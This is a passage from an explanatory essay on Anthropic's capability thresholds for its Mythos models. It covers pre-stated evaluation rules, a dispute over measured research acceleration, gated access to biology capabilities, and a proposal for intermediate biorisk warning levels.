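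No single number could measure whether a model can replace a specialist, but Anthropic could still state in advance what evidence would change its conclusion. It has already listed the weaknesses it considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, including a lack of new ideas and poor strategic judgment. It could turn that list into a rule. For example, the next model would cross the threshold if independent reviewers found important new ideas in a certain share of the reports and rated those reports feasible. Graders would still need judgment to apply the rule, but nobody could choose the standard after reading the reports.

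Even when a threshold is stated as a number, people can disagree about whether it has been crossed. One of Anthropic's criteria for dangerous automation of AI research is that AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated shortly before his review that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He disagreed with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Because the threshold is a number, both sides can argue about how to measure the acceleration, and better data could settle much of the dispute.

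Anthropic's safeguards don't depend entirely on the formal threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold, but thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. It restricted access to some of the model's biology capabilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. The public gets Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, and organizations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions.

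*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that many real decisions fall in this gray area, and proposes keeping the two biology thresholds and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. More levels would create more borderline scores to argue about, but each decision would matter less, because a strict or lenient grade would change one safeguard instead of all of them.
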